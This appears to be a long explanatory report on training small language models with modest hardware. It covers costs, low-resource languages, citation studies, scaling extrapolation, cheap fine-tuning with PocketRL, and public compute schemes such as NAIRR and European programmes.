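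Nobody could have produced either collection on one GPU in a reasonable time, but anyone can download both. The computing used to produce them is small per model when divided among all the models trained on them. Still, a model that one person trains "from scratch" on such text owes part of its quality to a large company's model, because Llama's judgments of what makes a good page partly shaped the text. Geiping and Goldstein's rules for cramming forbid this kind of help.

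Their encoder nearly matched BERT without training on text chosen by a larger model, so a useful model does not require such text. For decoders the evidence points the other way, though less directly, because sorting text by ready-made quality scores accounted for part of Puro-2B's low cost. A researcher who wants full control over the training data has to give up some of that saving or produce the scores independently.

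### Code, time and know-how

Knowing how to set up a training run can matter as much as the GPU. Khandelwal and colleagues timed the training of Pythia-160M with the default settings of standard software and again with the best settings they could find.

| Card | Price in 2024 | Days with default settings | Days with the best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $1,300 | 125 | 41 |
| A6000 | $4,800 | 124 | 29 |
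| A100 | $19,000 | 71 | 14 |
| H100 | $30,000 | 42 | 7 |

A well-configured RTX 3090 was as fast as an H100 with default settings and cost less than a twentieth as much. The best settings for a single card use existing techniques. They compile the model into faster code, use a faster implementation of attention and drop digits the calculation does not need. But a beginner has to know these options exist. Khandelwal and colleagues published a program that finds good settings automatically. They suspect that academics also lack experience with larger training runs.

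People can learn much of this from published code, such as Karpathy's nanochat. Lyra shows that someone can learn to train a model outside a university, but not how many people try and give up.

Training is also a small part of the time a research project takes. Projects in the survey by Hao and colleagues had a median of four contributors and lasted a median of 123 days, while the first phase of Li's run took three days. Most of the remaining time presumably goes into planning, preparing data, testing and writing, which a cheaper run does not shorten.

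People with the right background are as unevenly distributed as GPUs. The consultancy Genesis Analytics (2024) estimated that Israel has 9.5 times as many software engineers per person as South Africa, 40 times as many as Nigeria and 170 times as many as Ethiopia, though software engineers are only a rough proxy for people who could train a model. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) surveyed students and professionals in five African countries and found that lack of money, weak infrastructure and low awareness of the available courses kept people out of AI training. Respondents asked for mentors, internships and learning materials, and a cheap recipe for training a model provides at most the learning materials.

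### Languages that large models serve badly

Training on one GPU is most attractive when a language has little text and no company has built a good model for it. A gigabyte of text is about 250 million tokens, and Li's card could process it in less than two hours. Training usually makes many passes over such a small collection, but still needs little computing.

AfriBERTa is an early example. In *Small Data? No Problem!* (2021), Kelechi Ogueji, Yuxin Zhu and Jimmy Lin of the University of Waterloo in Canada trained encoders of up to 126 million parameters from scratch on less than a gigabyte of text in 11 African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Four of the languages had no language model before. By the 16-byte rule, the largest version needs about 2 GB of memory for its weights and training records, so it would fit on any of the cards discussed so far.

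AfriBERTa's developers compared it with two multilingual encoders, Google's mBERT and Facebook's XLM-R, on finding the names of people, places and organisations in ten languages and on sorting news articles by topic. AfriBERTa beat both models in several languages and was competitive overall, although XLM-R had learned from more than two terabytes of text in 100 languages, over 2,000 times as much as AfriBERTa. This is evidence that training related languages together can sometimes work better than adding languages with a lot of text, which researchers had assumed would help those with little.

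Goldfish extends the idea to decoders. In 2024 Tyler Chang, Catherine Arnett, Zhuowen Tu and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, released its more than 1,100 small models, which cover 350 languages. Each model was trained on a single language, using 5, 10 or 100 megabytes or a gigabyte of text, depending on what was available. The largest have 125 million parameters. Training all the models took about 165 exaFLOP, roughly a two-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3. At the speed of Li's run, one L20 could do it in about two months.

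On FLORES, a collection of the same passages translated into 204 languages, the Goldfish models predicted sentences better than three multilingual models (BLOOM, XGLM and MaLA-500) in 98 languages, despite being more than ten times smaller. A bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it, did better than the 4.5-billion-parameter XGLM in 24% of languages and the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM in 43%.

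The Goldfish models did much worse than the large multilingual models on reasoning tests. Chang and colleagues concluded that training on many languages improves general reasoning more than basic fluency. A small monolingual model therefore suits tasks such as spelling correction, predictive typing or sorting short texts, but is a poor choice for answering questions. The comparison dates from 2024 and used older multilingual models, so newer ones may have overtaken Goldfish in many of the 98 languages.

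AfriBERTa and Goldfish support the claim that small models can serve neglected languages, but neither shows that cheap training has opened research to the people who speak them. AfriBERTa came from a Canadian university and Goldfish from a Californian one. Serblo 125m, the work of an independent developer, is a better example of access, but it drew on 70.8 billion tokens of text, and few African languages have nearly that much. The smallest Goldfish models were trained on 5 megabytes of text, slightly more than the King James Bible. For languages with so little text, collecting more would probably help more than a faster GPU.

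## Whether research on small models carries weight

Anyone with a GPU, suitable text and the skill to train a small model can run experiments on it, but sceptics doubt that the results will matter. Well-equipped groups may get most of the recognition, and findings from small models may not hold for the large ones that most people use.

### Hardware, citations and awards

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from the main programmes of three leading NLP conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) from 2020 to 2025. They used a language model to find the type and number of GPUs each paper mentioned. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both. They defined a paper's GPU capability as the number of GPUs in its largest set-up multiplied by the card's peak speed.

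Median hardware capability rose from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the peak speed of two A100s. The share of papers reporting only one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% to 35.9% over the same period. An RTX 5090 peaks at about 209 trillion operations a second at the same precision, a sixth of the 2025 median.

Citations and awards were spread much more evenly than hardware. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top 20% of papers by hardware capability had between 83.9% and 89.9% of all the capability, but only 27 to 32% of the citations and 20 to 33% of the awards. Their share of citations was roughly one and a half times the 20% or so expected if hardware made no difference. Of these papers, 85.5% were not among the most cited tenth.

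Papers with more hardware also tend to differ in topic and team size. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked each paper's citations against those of papers from the same year on the same topic, and adjusted for the conference, team size and number of institutions. Ten times the hardware capability was associated with a citation rank 3.52 percentage points higher. By that estimate, a paper using one RTX 5090 would rank less than three percentage points below a similar paper using the median hardware of 2025, though the estimate comes from papers published up to 2023.

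Adding capability to the statistical model raised R², the share of variation explained, by only 0.0042. Little else predicts citations well either. In a subset of 2,077 papers, year, conference, topic and team together explained about 9% of the variation. With a different ranking from the publication database OpenAlex, a tenfold increase in capability was associated with a difference of only 1.26 points, which could be chance.

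The pattern was similar in Findings, which publishes papers that the same conferences accept but leave out of the main programme. Only 111 of 5,357 papers won awards, too few to support firm conclusions. Papers with ten times as many GPUs had about 1.7 times the odds of an award, while newer chips made no clear difference.

### Why another study found a stronger link

Hao and colleagues reported that greater GPU access was associated with more citations and higher acceptance rates. They studied 5,889 papers on foundation models accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024.

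Hao and colleagues have little evidence on acceptance. Of the eight conferences, only ICLR publishes the papers it rejects, so they could compare accepted papers with only about 600 rejected or withdrawn ones. The accepted papers used more GPUs on average and had larger teams, but the distributions overlapped so much that the researchers describe them as very similar.

The evidence on citations is better, and it is compatible with Chen's. A few papers attract an enormous number of citations. Papers in Hao's collection had a mean of 40 citations and a median of 8. A modest tendency for the most cited papers to use more hardware therefore has a large effect on averages and a small one on ranks. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast, with ten times the capability associated with 61% more expected citations but only 3.52 points in rank.

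Hao and colleagues studied only papers about foundation models, while Chen and colleagues included areas such as syntax and sentiment analysis, where researchers generally use less hardware. Hao and colleagues also compared institutions without adjusting for reputation, and well-equipped institutions are often famous. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' earlier citations and their institutions' standing, the advantage shrank from 3.13 points to 2.74. Hardware therefore seems to help a little on average, and many papers do well without much of it.

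Neither study can show what a lack of hardware prevents, because both leave out experiments that researchers like Lee's respondents could not run. Comparing published papers could also understate the disadvantage. If reviewers expect large experiments, a paper that used little hardware has to be better in other ways to be accepted, and might then be cited as often as one that used more.

The hardware figures are incomplete as well. They count someone who ran one GPU for an afternoon the same as someone who ran it for six months. Chen and colleagues looked for running times and similar details in 240 papers that named their GPUs, and found any in only 92. About half of all the papers named no identifiable GPU. Some of that research may have used large models over the internet, which takes a lot of computing on someone else's machines.

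Conferences can decide how much weight to give small experiments. The *Review Guidelines* for COLM, a conference on language modelling, remind reviewers that most researchers have no access to large-scale computing. They acknowledge that some small-scale results will not hold at larger scale, but ask reviewers to "make a bet on them" anyway. Reviewers may not follow this advice.

Recognition looks much less equal in research on model architecture, the design of the network itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, found that academics wrote about a third of the papers but received less than 10% of the citations, so the average industry paper was cited more than four times as often as the average academic one. Some of the difference probably arises because companies release models that other people use and then cite. But Wang and colleagues also blame the academic papers, which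 often test a new design at one small size against an inconsistent baseline, so readers can't tell whether it would help a larger model.

### When a small result predicts a larger one

A scaling law makes the problem more precise. Wang and colleagues fit the loss of a model trained with C FLOP as

L(C) = L∞ + α × C^−γ

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of computing can remove, α sets how far above it the model starts, and γ sets how quickly extra computing closes the gap. Suppose that a new method lowers α and leaves the other two alone. It then reaches any given loss with a fixed fraction of the old method's computing, whether the model is small or large. If α falls by 10% and γ is 0.2, for example, the new method needs about 59% as much. A small experiment can measure that saving.

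If the new method changes γ, the saving depends on the budget. It may grow from tiny in a small run to huge in a large one, or the old method may be better up to some budget and worse beyond it. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with an experiment at a single size.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found both kinds of change by training models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They took a modern Transformer and undid several improvements made since 2017, including newer ways of encoding word positions and rescaling the numbers inside the network. As computing increased, the old and new versions improved at nearly the same rate, so these changes should help a large model about as much as a small one. Most of the changes reduced the computing needed by less than half.

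The Transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew as the target loss fell. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. It needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the computing budgets of 2017 and got a factor of about 77.

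An earlier study estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold of that gain at small compute budgets, and they attribute most of the rest to changes that help more as budgets grow. This implies that better methods have helped large developers more than people with one GPU. However, their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for large budgets are extrapolated from small models.

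Extrapolations from small models have gone wrong before. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the errors in Kaplan's scaling laws partly to the small models in the original experiments. Kaplan's advice and DeepMind's later advice lead to similar efficiency within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and diverge only at larger scales.

*ArchSpace* is a public platform intended to make small experiments on architecture more trustworthy. Contributors train a new design at five compute budgets, from 1 to 100 exaFLOP, fit a curve to the results, and compare it with the curve for an established design. They then train a model of 1 billion parameters on about 160 billion tokens to see whether the gain lasts.

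The smallest version of the first stage trains one model at each budget, using about 144 exaFLOP in total. That would take five to eight weeks at the speed of Li's card, or less than a week on an H100 running as fast as those that trained Olmo 3. The second stage would take the H100 more than another month. One well-equipped researcher could do all this, but not many times a year.

Wang and colleagues also warn against comparing unfinished runs. A design that is ahead partway through training can fall behind as the learning rate drops at the end, so stopping a slow run early to save time can lead to the wrong conclusion.

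### A successful prediction

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmicro, a set of five small models, on 30 November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* describes how Ai2 fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller models, which have 275 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and used it to predict the score of the largest, which has 2.7 billion. The prediction was within 0.3 points of the actual score of 56.5, an average over tests that include reading, mathematics and coding. The smallest model scored 27.4.

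*Olmicro* (2026), a summary of the technical report on a Korean programming forum, gives the training times, which are estimates that assume the chips reach half their peak speed. The last column shows these times multiplied by eight.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Time on eight B300s | Time on one B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 million | 623 billion | 1 day | 8 days |
| 450 million | 954 billion | 2.8 days | 22 days |
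| 810 million | 1.62 trillion | 8.8 days | 10 weeks |
| 1.4 billion | 2.79 trillion | 28 days | 7 months |
| 2.7 billion | 5.27 trillion | 103 days | 2 years and 3 months |

The prediction is accurate, but the predicted model was only about twice the size of the largest model used to make the prediction and took less than four times as much computing. The four smaller models together took about 40% as much computing as the larger one. Predicting a score this way is useful to a laboratory planning a single larger run, but forecasting a frontier model from a week on one GPU would require a much larger extrapolation.

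Ai2 also kept conditions unusually constant, giving all five models the same design and the same number of pretraining tokens per parameter, about 2,000. The result therefore shows that one recipe improves smoothly with size. A researcher usually wants to know which of two recipes is better, and the answer can change with size even when both improve smoothly.

### Results that changed with scale

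Some comparisons have reversed over a similar step in size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments on how many times to repeat a limited collection of text during training. With text derived from Wikipedia, a model of 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24, but a model of 80 million parameters did better with 24, which gave a loss 0.139 lower (13% lower perplexity). Measuring the small model more precisely would not have revealed this reversal. Anyone training on a small collection of text in a neglected language also has to choose how many times to repeat it.

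Rankings of fine-tuning data are somewhat more stable. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test in which researchers chose training examples using a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then used the same selections on a model with 7 billion. The top two selections swapped places by a negligible margin, and the third fell to fifth. Another selection scored almost six points below the winner on the small model but came within 0.2 points of it on the large one. The small model could thus identify good selections, but it was a poor guide to how much better one was than another.

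Tests on small models may overstate or understate how well an architecture works at scale. Hybrid models, including Olmicro, combine attention with layers that carry a running summary, much as an LSTM does. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the early ones "fell over a bit when scaled up", which is partly why developers lost interest in them. For a newer hybrid, Ai2 (2026) predicts that the saving in training tokens will grow with the model's size, so tests on a small model would understate it. That prediction comes from a scaling law rather than from very large training runs.

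A negative result may also hold at only one scale. Reinforcement learning did not improve Li's 135-million-parameter model at school mathematics. Ai2 reports that further training substantially improved mathematical reasoning even in its smallest models, which start at 275 million parameters. Those models had also processed nearly 50 times as much text as Li's, so size may not explain the difference. Either way, Li's result does not show that the method fails on small models generally.

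For anything that affects how a model learns, results at two or three scales, such as Geiping and Goldstein's at 1 and 16 times the compute, are much stronger evidence than a better measurement at a single scale. Someone with one GPU can often test several scales by making the smallest models smaller.

### Questions that suit a small model

Some research deliberately studies training at a small scale. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, roughly what a child encounters by early adolescence. A stricter category allows only 10 million. Its organisers include Alex Warstadt, who led the work on the CoLA grammar test. Li's card could process 100 million words in about an hour, so 20 passes would take less than a day.

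In the first round of the BabyLM Challenge, the winning entries used an improved variant of BERT and beat some models trained on trillions of words. Many other entrants tried ordering the text from simple to complex, as a child might encounter it, mostly without success. Researchers can use these results to estimate how much language can be learned from limited text, which they cannot do with a model trained on most of the web. The results are weaker evidence about how children learn, because children also see, hear and talk to people.

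Even this kind of finding may not apply outside its own setting. The BabyLM results could suggest that the order of the text hardly matters, but one of the main savings in Puro-2B came from putting the better text last. The two projects ordered text by different criteria and used very different amounts of it.

Small models also make it practical to repeat a whole training run with one thing changed. Gross and colleagues pretrained their six-layer encoder on 40,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, then pretrained it again on text that lacked many of the words in the later classification test. Accuracy fell about as far as it did when they cut the text to 5,000 paragraphs. They also found that five different one-layer encoders, voting together, could match the six-layer one. Each comparison needed several pretraining runs, which would take far too much compute with a large model.

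Research on training dynamics, or how a model's abilities develop during training, requires copies of the model saved at many stages. Researchers usually use Pythia, a set of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard exam-style test, so it is of little use for studying more advanced abilities. Ai2 intends Olmicro as a modern replacement and has published 1,707 saved copies, along with the training data and code.

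These copies reduce the computing an experiment needs, because a researcher can load a half-trained model and change the rest of its training without repeating the first half. For the smallest Olmicro model, the second training stage covers 100 billion tokens, which would take a little over a day on one B300 at the average rate in the table.

Patterns in training often recur across model sizes, though not always at the same time. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports how many independent directions a model's internal numbers effectively use on a task. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, this count fell sharply within the first few hundred training steps and then partly recovered. The 2.8-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, and the count ranked the seven tasks in almost the same order. This is encouraging for small-scale work, but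 both models had the same design and training text.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared six sizes of Pythia model and found that the contribution of training text to learning followed a similar overall pattern over the course of training. It peaked in the middle of training for every model except the smallest, and several changes came later in smaller models than in larger ones. A study of only a small model could therefore find the order in which changes occur in larger models but misjudge when they occur.

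Chance differences between runs are another reason to train several small models instead of a single larger one. For *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), Stanford researchers trained five copies each of two GPT-2 sizes, changing only the random seed. Each copy processed 209 billion tokens, and one copy of the smaller size would take about two months on Li's card. Shorter runs would make such repetition possible on one GPU.

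Interpretability research tries to work out what a model computes internally, and much of it starts with small networks because people can examine their parts individually. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic studied induction heads, parts of a Transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In small models made only of attention layers, they intervened on these parts and showed that the heads helped the model continue a pattern. Their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational. The small models gave the researchers a specific mechanism to look for, but confirming its role in large models required access to those models.

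## Training from scratch compared with open weights, fine-tuning and shared computers

Pretraining a language model on one GPU is a waste of time and electricity for a researcher who only wants a good model, because they can download a much better one than that GPU could train. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, is free, and Luo and colleagues estimate that training it costs more than $1.5 million in computing. Even the best results from modest hardware have ended up close to models that anyone can download. Puro-2B used 22,514 GPU-hours to come near Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the crammed encoder came near BERT.

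Until recently, the difficulty of changing a downloaded model was an argument for small-scale pretraining. A single gaming card can run a model with 7 billion parameters, but adjusting all of its weights takes about 112 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, more than any gaming card has. Better software has now weakened this argument too.

### Adapting a 7-billion-parameter model for $4.71

Chung and Du (2026), in *PocketRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a model of this size further on one RTX 5090 in 7.3 hours. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open-weight model for mathematics. In each of 500 steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 16 problems, and a program checked the final results. The run cost $4.71 at 64.5 cents an hour, the average rental price they found for the card in late November 2026. That is about twice the rate Luo and colleagues assumed. At the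 higher rate, the best version of Puro-2B would cost about $14,500 instead of $6,890.

The model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 13.4% to 43.0%. Six models that other researchers trained from the same starting point averaged 42.1%, and Chung and Du estimate that each cost between $54 and $1,077 to train.

The improvement looks larger than it is because these tests have the model choose each token with some randomness, which lowers the starting model's scores. On MATH-500, one of the six test sets, the starting model scored 30.2% with this randomness and 50.0% when it always chose the most probable token. The trained model scored 79.9%, about 30 points above the higher figure.

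Reinforcement learning had not helped Li's decoder, probably because the decoder almost never produced a correct answer to learn from. A downloaded model produces correct answers far more often. Chung and Du's run also used less electricity, about 4.2 kilowatt-hours at the card's rated power, which is a sixth of what Li's card used for its first 10 billion tokens.

### How PocketRL saves memory

The table shows what the card has to hold throughout training, in GiB, a unit about 7% larger than the GB.

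| Contents of memory | Standard training | PocketRL |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for writing answers | 14.2 | shared with the row below |
| Weights for training | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| More precise copy of the weights | 28.4 | none |
| Rounding remainders | none | 3.0 |
| Optimizer's records | 56.7 | 0.6 |
| Total | 113 | 18 |

The optimizer normally keeps two records for every weight. Chung and Du shrink these records with a method called ActGRA. Each token's correction to a layer's weights is its input to the layer multiplied by an error signal from the layer's output. The total correction is therefore a mixture of the inputs, which mostly vary along a few directions. ActGRA finds 128 directions that cover much of this variation and stores only the part of the correction that lies along them. It looks for new directions every eight steps because the inputs change as the model learns.

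Keeping only 128 directions of the correction reduces the optimizer's records from 32 million numbers to about 1 million for a weight table with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, those directions held 45.5% of the correction, measured by its squared size, compared with 7.3% for an earlier method that picked directions at random.

PocketRL also saves memory by storing the weights in 16 bits. Standard training keeps a more precise copy because the corrections in reinforcement learning are often so small that rounding to 16 bits erases them. PocketRL records the amount lost to rounding in four extra bits per weight and adds it to the next correction, so small changes accumulate. When Chung and Du left out these four bits, the smaller model's score on MATH-500 fell from 69% to 61%. PocketRL also uses the same 16-bit weights to generate answers, which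 removes the need for a second copy.

Discarding more than half of each correction did no visible harm. Uncompressed training on two H100s averaged 40.1% on the six test sets, three points below the compressed version. Chung and Du suspect that compression filters out some of the noise in the rewards. But they used the same learning rate for both methods, and uncompressed training might do better with a rate tuned for it.

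Older methods are good enough for smaller models. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, matched ActGRA on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but ran out of memory on the RTX 5090 with the larger one. Shin (2025), in *Can A Gamer Train A Mathematical Reasoning Model?*, had already used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on a 16 GB gaming card.

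Chung and Du tested only mathematics and only Qwen models. Their kind of reinforcement learning also needs a program that can check the answers, which is easy to write for sums but hard to write for essays. The $4.71 excludes the cost of the experiments behind the recipe. An AI agent that they ran on a research platform found both memory-saving methods and wrote the first version of the code, but they do not give the cost of that search. They then repeated the experiments with more models and random seeds. Training with the same code on four RTX 5090s raised the average score of a 2026 model with 27 billion parameters from 47.9% to 64.7% for about $24.

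### Choosing the data and knowing where it came from

Adapting a model cannot undo the choices its developer made before release. Alibaba chose the text that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from and fixed its token vocabulary. Someone who needs different training text or a different vocabulary has to train a model from scratch, as serblo 125m's developer did to encode Serbian in fewer tokens.

The case for training from scratch is clearest when certain information must be kept out of a model. Constantin trained the 340-million-parameter model only on English texts from before 1900 to exclude information about computers, atomic bombs and spaceships. Constantin was inspired by a model that Hayk Grigorian had trained on 90 GB of London texts from the 1800s. Fine-tuning a modern model on old books would have changed its style, but its weights would still reflect the modern text it was first trained on.

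Besides the $80 for GPUs, the project took three months of daily effort, most of it on data. Scanned books and newspapers were full of broken words. Constantin discarded every document without a reliable date, even good ones, and was certain of the year for only 5,300 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. An early version trained on the files in alphabetical order, so it learned from clean books first and then got steadily worse as it reached the badly scanned text.

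Constantin still cannot guarantee that the training data contains no text from after 1900. This limits the model's use for the "Albert Einstein test", which tests whether a model trained only on earlier text could arrive at Einstein's discoveries.

Other people have since released much larger historical models, including Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, and TypewriterLM, with about 7 billion. Someone who only wants a Victorian-sounding chatbot can therefore download one. Training a new model is necessary for a different cut-off date, a particular city or a language that nobody has covered.

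Wanting to know where the training text came from is a weaker reason to pretrain, because a researcher can download an open-recipe model and inspect its sources. The researcher needs to pretrain only if they want to leave some of those sources out.

### Watching a model learn

Researchers can see the result of training in finished weights, but not which choices caused it. Luo and colleagues compared two versions of Puro-2B trained on data in different orders, and fine-tuned both on school mathematics, on mathematics and code together, and on a mixture of general instructions. The version whose original training ended with the better-rated text stayed ahead in all three cases, including at following instructions.

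The comparison shows that pretraining decisions can still affect a model after fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about the effect of text order, because the constant learning rate and averaged weights could explain part of the lead.

This part of the training used 96 GPUs. Researchers with one GPU can study similar questions with much smaller models, or continue training from one of Olmicro's checkpoints and accept the developer's choices for the earlier training.

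### Pretraining as a way to learn

A weak model is not a problem for teaching. Besides Karpathy's nanochat, several libraries are now designed to make the code for training a model easy to follow.

*OpenLanguageModel* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a free library developed at Plaksha University in India. The code for a model lists its parts in the same order as a textbook diagram, so a student can find the attention step and replace it by changing one line. Its course begins with tokens and next-token prediction, moves on to a small training run, and ends with experiments on model design that use the same code. The library detects the available hardware and runs on a CPU, one GPU or several.

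On one A100, the library processed about 17,800 tokens a second with a model of 348 million parameters. Training that model on 20 tokens per parameter would take four and a half days, which suits a student project better than a weekly exercise. Making the same four changes to a model's design took 117 lines of new code in this library, 171 in LitGPT and 195 in Pico, two libraries with similar aims.

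In a survey of 20 early users, which Mankash and colleagues describe as a convenience sample, the library scored 73.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and all 20 agreed that the model designs were understandable. The survey measured whether users liked the library, not whether they learned more from it than they would have from fine-tuning a downloaded model.

### The US National AI Research Resource

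Publicly funded computers are a third route, and people can use them to pretrain a model or adapt one. In the United States, the main scheme for AI is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run as a pilot since January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers free time on university supercomputers, as well as services donated by companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

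In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The NSF expects the centre to run a national portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply the computers. The award pays for this work and does not by itself add GPUs. Sourwine, a writer for the Center for Digital Education, reported from a conference session that a shortage of GPUs limits both experts and newcomers on NAIRR.

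According to *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), everyone on a project must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, though most of the computers are open to people of any citizenship. Applicants need an institutional email address, so an independent developer with only a personal address cannot apply. Graduate students can apply with a letter from a faculty adviser, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding calls.

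A short request, for up to three months on one computer, gets an answer within two weeks. A full request requires a proposal of up to three pages. The answer can take three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Li's run took 72 hours, so it could finish before even a short request was answered.

Applicants also need to estimate how much computing time their experiments will take. Michael and Middelkoop describe a weak proposal that requested 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each but cited earlier experiments that took 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours, with no calculation connecting the two. A good proposal started from a measured 500 GPU-hours per training run and multiplied that by the number of runs planned. Reviewers also look for experience at a similar scale, which beginners don't have. The short requests exist partly so that people can gain it.

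These demands help explain why researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up 71% of the users of national resources and used about three quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer add that staff with heavy teaching loads and little administrative help have the least time to write proposals. The NSF's other main scheme, ACCESS, offers small allocations with quick approval, but the award that supports it ends in 2027.

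### Training on spare GPU time

A project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested whether researchers could train models on scattered GPUs instead of waiting for a block of identical ones. *The PATh to NAIRR* (Ross, 2026) describes more than 30 protein language models trained partly on NAIRR computers and partly on a national pool of spare machines. Each pass through the data took about 16 GPU-hours, after which the program saved the model and continued at another site. The project used 19,695 GPU-hours at 13 sites on nine types of GPU.

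These models learned about as well as ones trained on a single type of GPU, but their results varied more. The university's Center for High Throughput Computing went further, claiming in *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) that there was no loss of quality at all. It also suggested that the method would let any researcher anywhere make breakthroughs. Ross is more cautious, and says that the software connecting the NAIRR computers to the pool is still unpolished.

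The method suits small models especially well. The protein models needed about 60 GB of GPU memory, which few of the spare machines have. Ross's group is now training smaller models, each for a single protein, because far more GPUs can hold them and their shorter jobs are less likely to be interrupted.

### FABRIC

FABRIC is an NSF-funded network of computers for experiments, mainly in networking and distributed computing, that academics can use for free. Rao (2026), in *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC*, counted 173 GPUs at 39 sites in North America and Europe. Rao wants academics to use them to pretrain small models on specialist text, partly because fine-tuning large general models can be slow and expensive. PocketRL weakens that argument for models with 7 billion parameters, at least in subjects where a program can check the answers.

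Rao trained the medium and large versions of GPT-2 on a cluster of two pairs of GPUs, each card with only 16 or 24 GB of memory. On four cards in Texas, all but one of the methods ran out of memory with the large version, so Rao also tested a shortened one. The fastest method trained the shortened version at 8.7 trillion operations a second. Li's single L20 averaged about 31 trillion by the 6-FLOP rule, although the two counts may not be exactly comparable. Network delays slowed training further when the two pairs were in different cities.

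Using FABRIC also takes some skill. According to ACCESS's *Fabric*, users build their own virtual machines, choose the components and renew the lease before it runs out. There is no queue, but users may need extra permission for GPUs, which are not always available. FABRIC's rules allow faculty and senior technical staff to lead projects. Students cannot lead them, and postdoctoral researchers can only by exception, but a project leader can add either as members. FABRIC is therefore useful for learning to train across several machines, but it is a poor substitute for a single modern GPU.

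### Schemes in Europe

The Swiss AI Initiative offers far more computing, with 10 to 20 million GPU-hours set aside for 2026 and monthly reviews of small applications, according to its *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* (2026). A small project can receive up to 32,000 GPU-hours over six months on Alps, the national supercomputer. That is more than the best version of Puro-2B used, and the chips are much faster. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* page, at least one key participant must be from a Swiss academic institution, and the results must be open.

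Under the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's (CSCS) *Machine Learning Platform project policies*, a project that falls too far behind schedule in using its granted hours loses part of them. For example, a project with 6,000 hours over six months that used only 200 in its third month could lose 300. Someone who spends three months cleaning scanned books, as Constantin did, would do better to apply once the data is ready.

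Some other schemes are easier to enter. Britain's Gateway route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, gives UK-based researchers up to 10,000 GPU-hours within three months and welcomes first-time users. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*, the EU's supercomputing body has a "Playground" that gives small firms, start-ups and beginners access within two working days, and academics can apply through a separate call for science.

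All these allowances are much larger than a single small run needs. Li's 72 hours would use less than 1% of a Gateway award. A researcher working at this scale would gain most from repeating a run many times with different seeds or model sizes.

### The three routes side by side

| | Pretraining on one GPU | Adapting a downloaded model | Shared public computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the researcher | About €10 of electricity for a run like Li's on a card already owned, or $72 for a day on a rented H100 | $4.71 of rental for PocketRL's 7B model | Free, apart from the time spent on applications |
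| Hardware | A gaming card with 8 GB or more | 16 GB for a 1.5B model, 32 GB for a 7B model | An ordinary computer to log in from |
| Waiting | None | None | Two days to more than three months |
| Control | Text, tokens, order and design | Further training only | As much as the project needs, within the scheme's rules |
| Model quality | Close to BERT for sorting short texts, about GPT-2 for writing | Far better, including on mathematics | Depends on the hours awarded and the starting point |
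| Electricity, with overhead | 53 kWh for Li's first phase | About 9 kWh for PocketRL | Depends on the run |
| What it democratises | Development, for anyone with a card and the skill | Use, and part of development | Development, mainly for people at eligible institutions |

The electricity figure for PocketRL leaves out Alibaba's original training of the model, which must have used far more. Many users share the result of that training, and another download does not add to the electricity it used.
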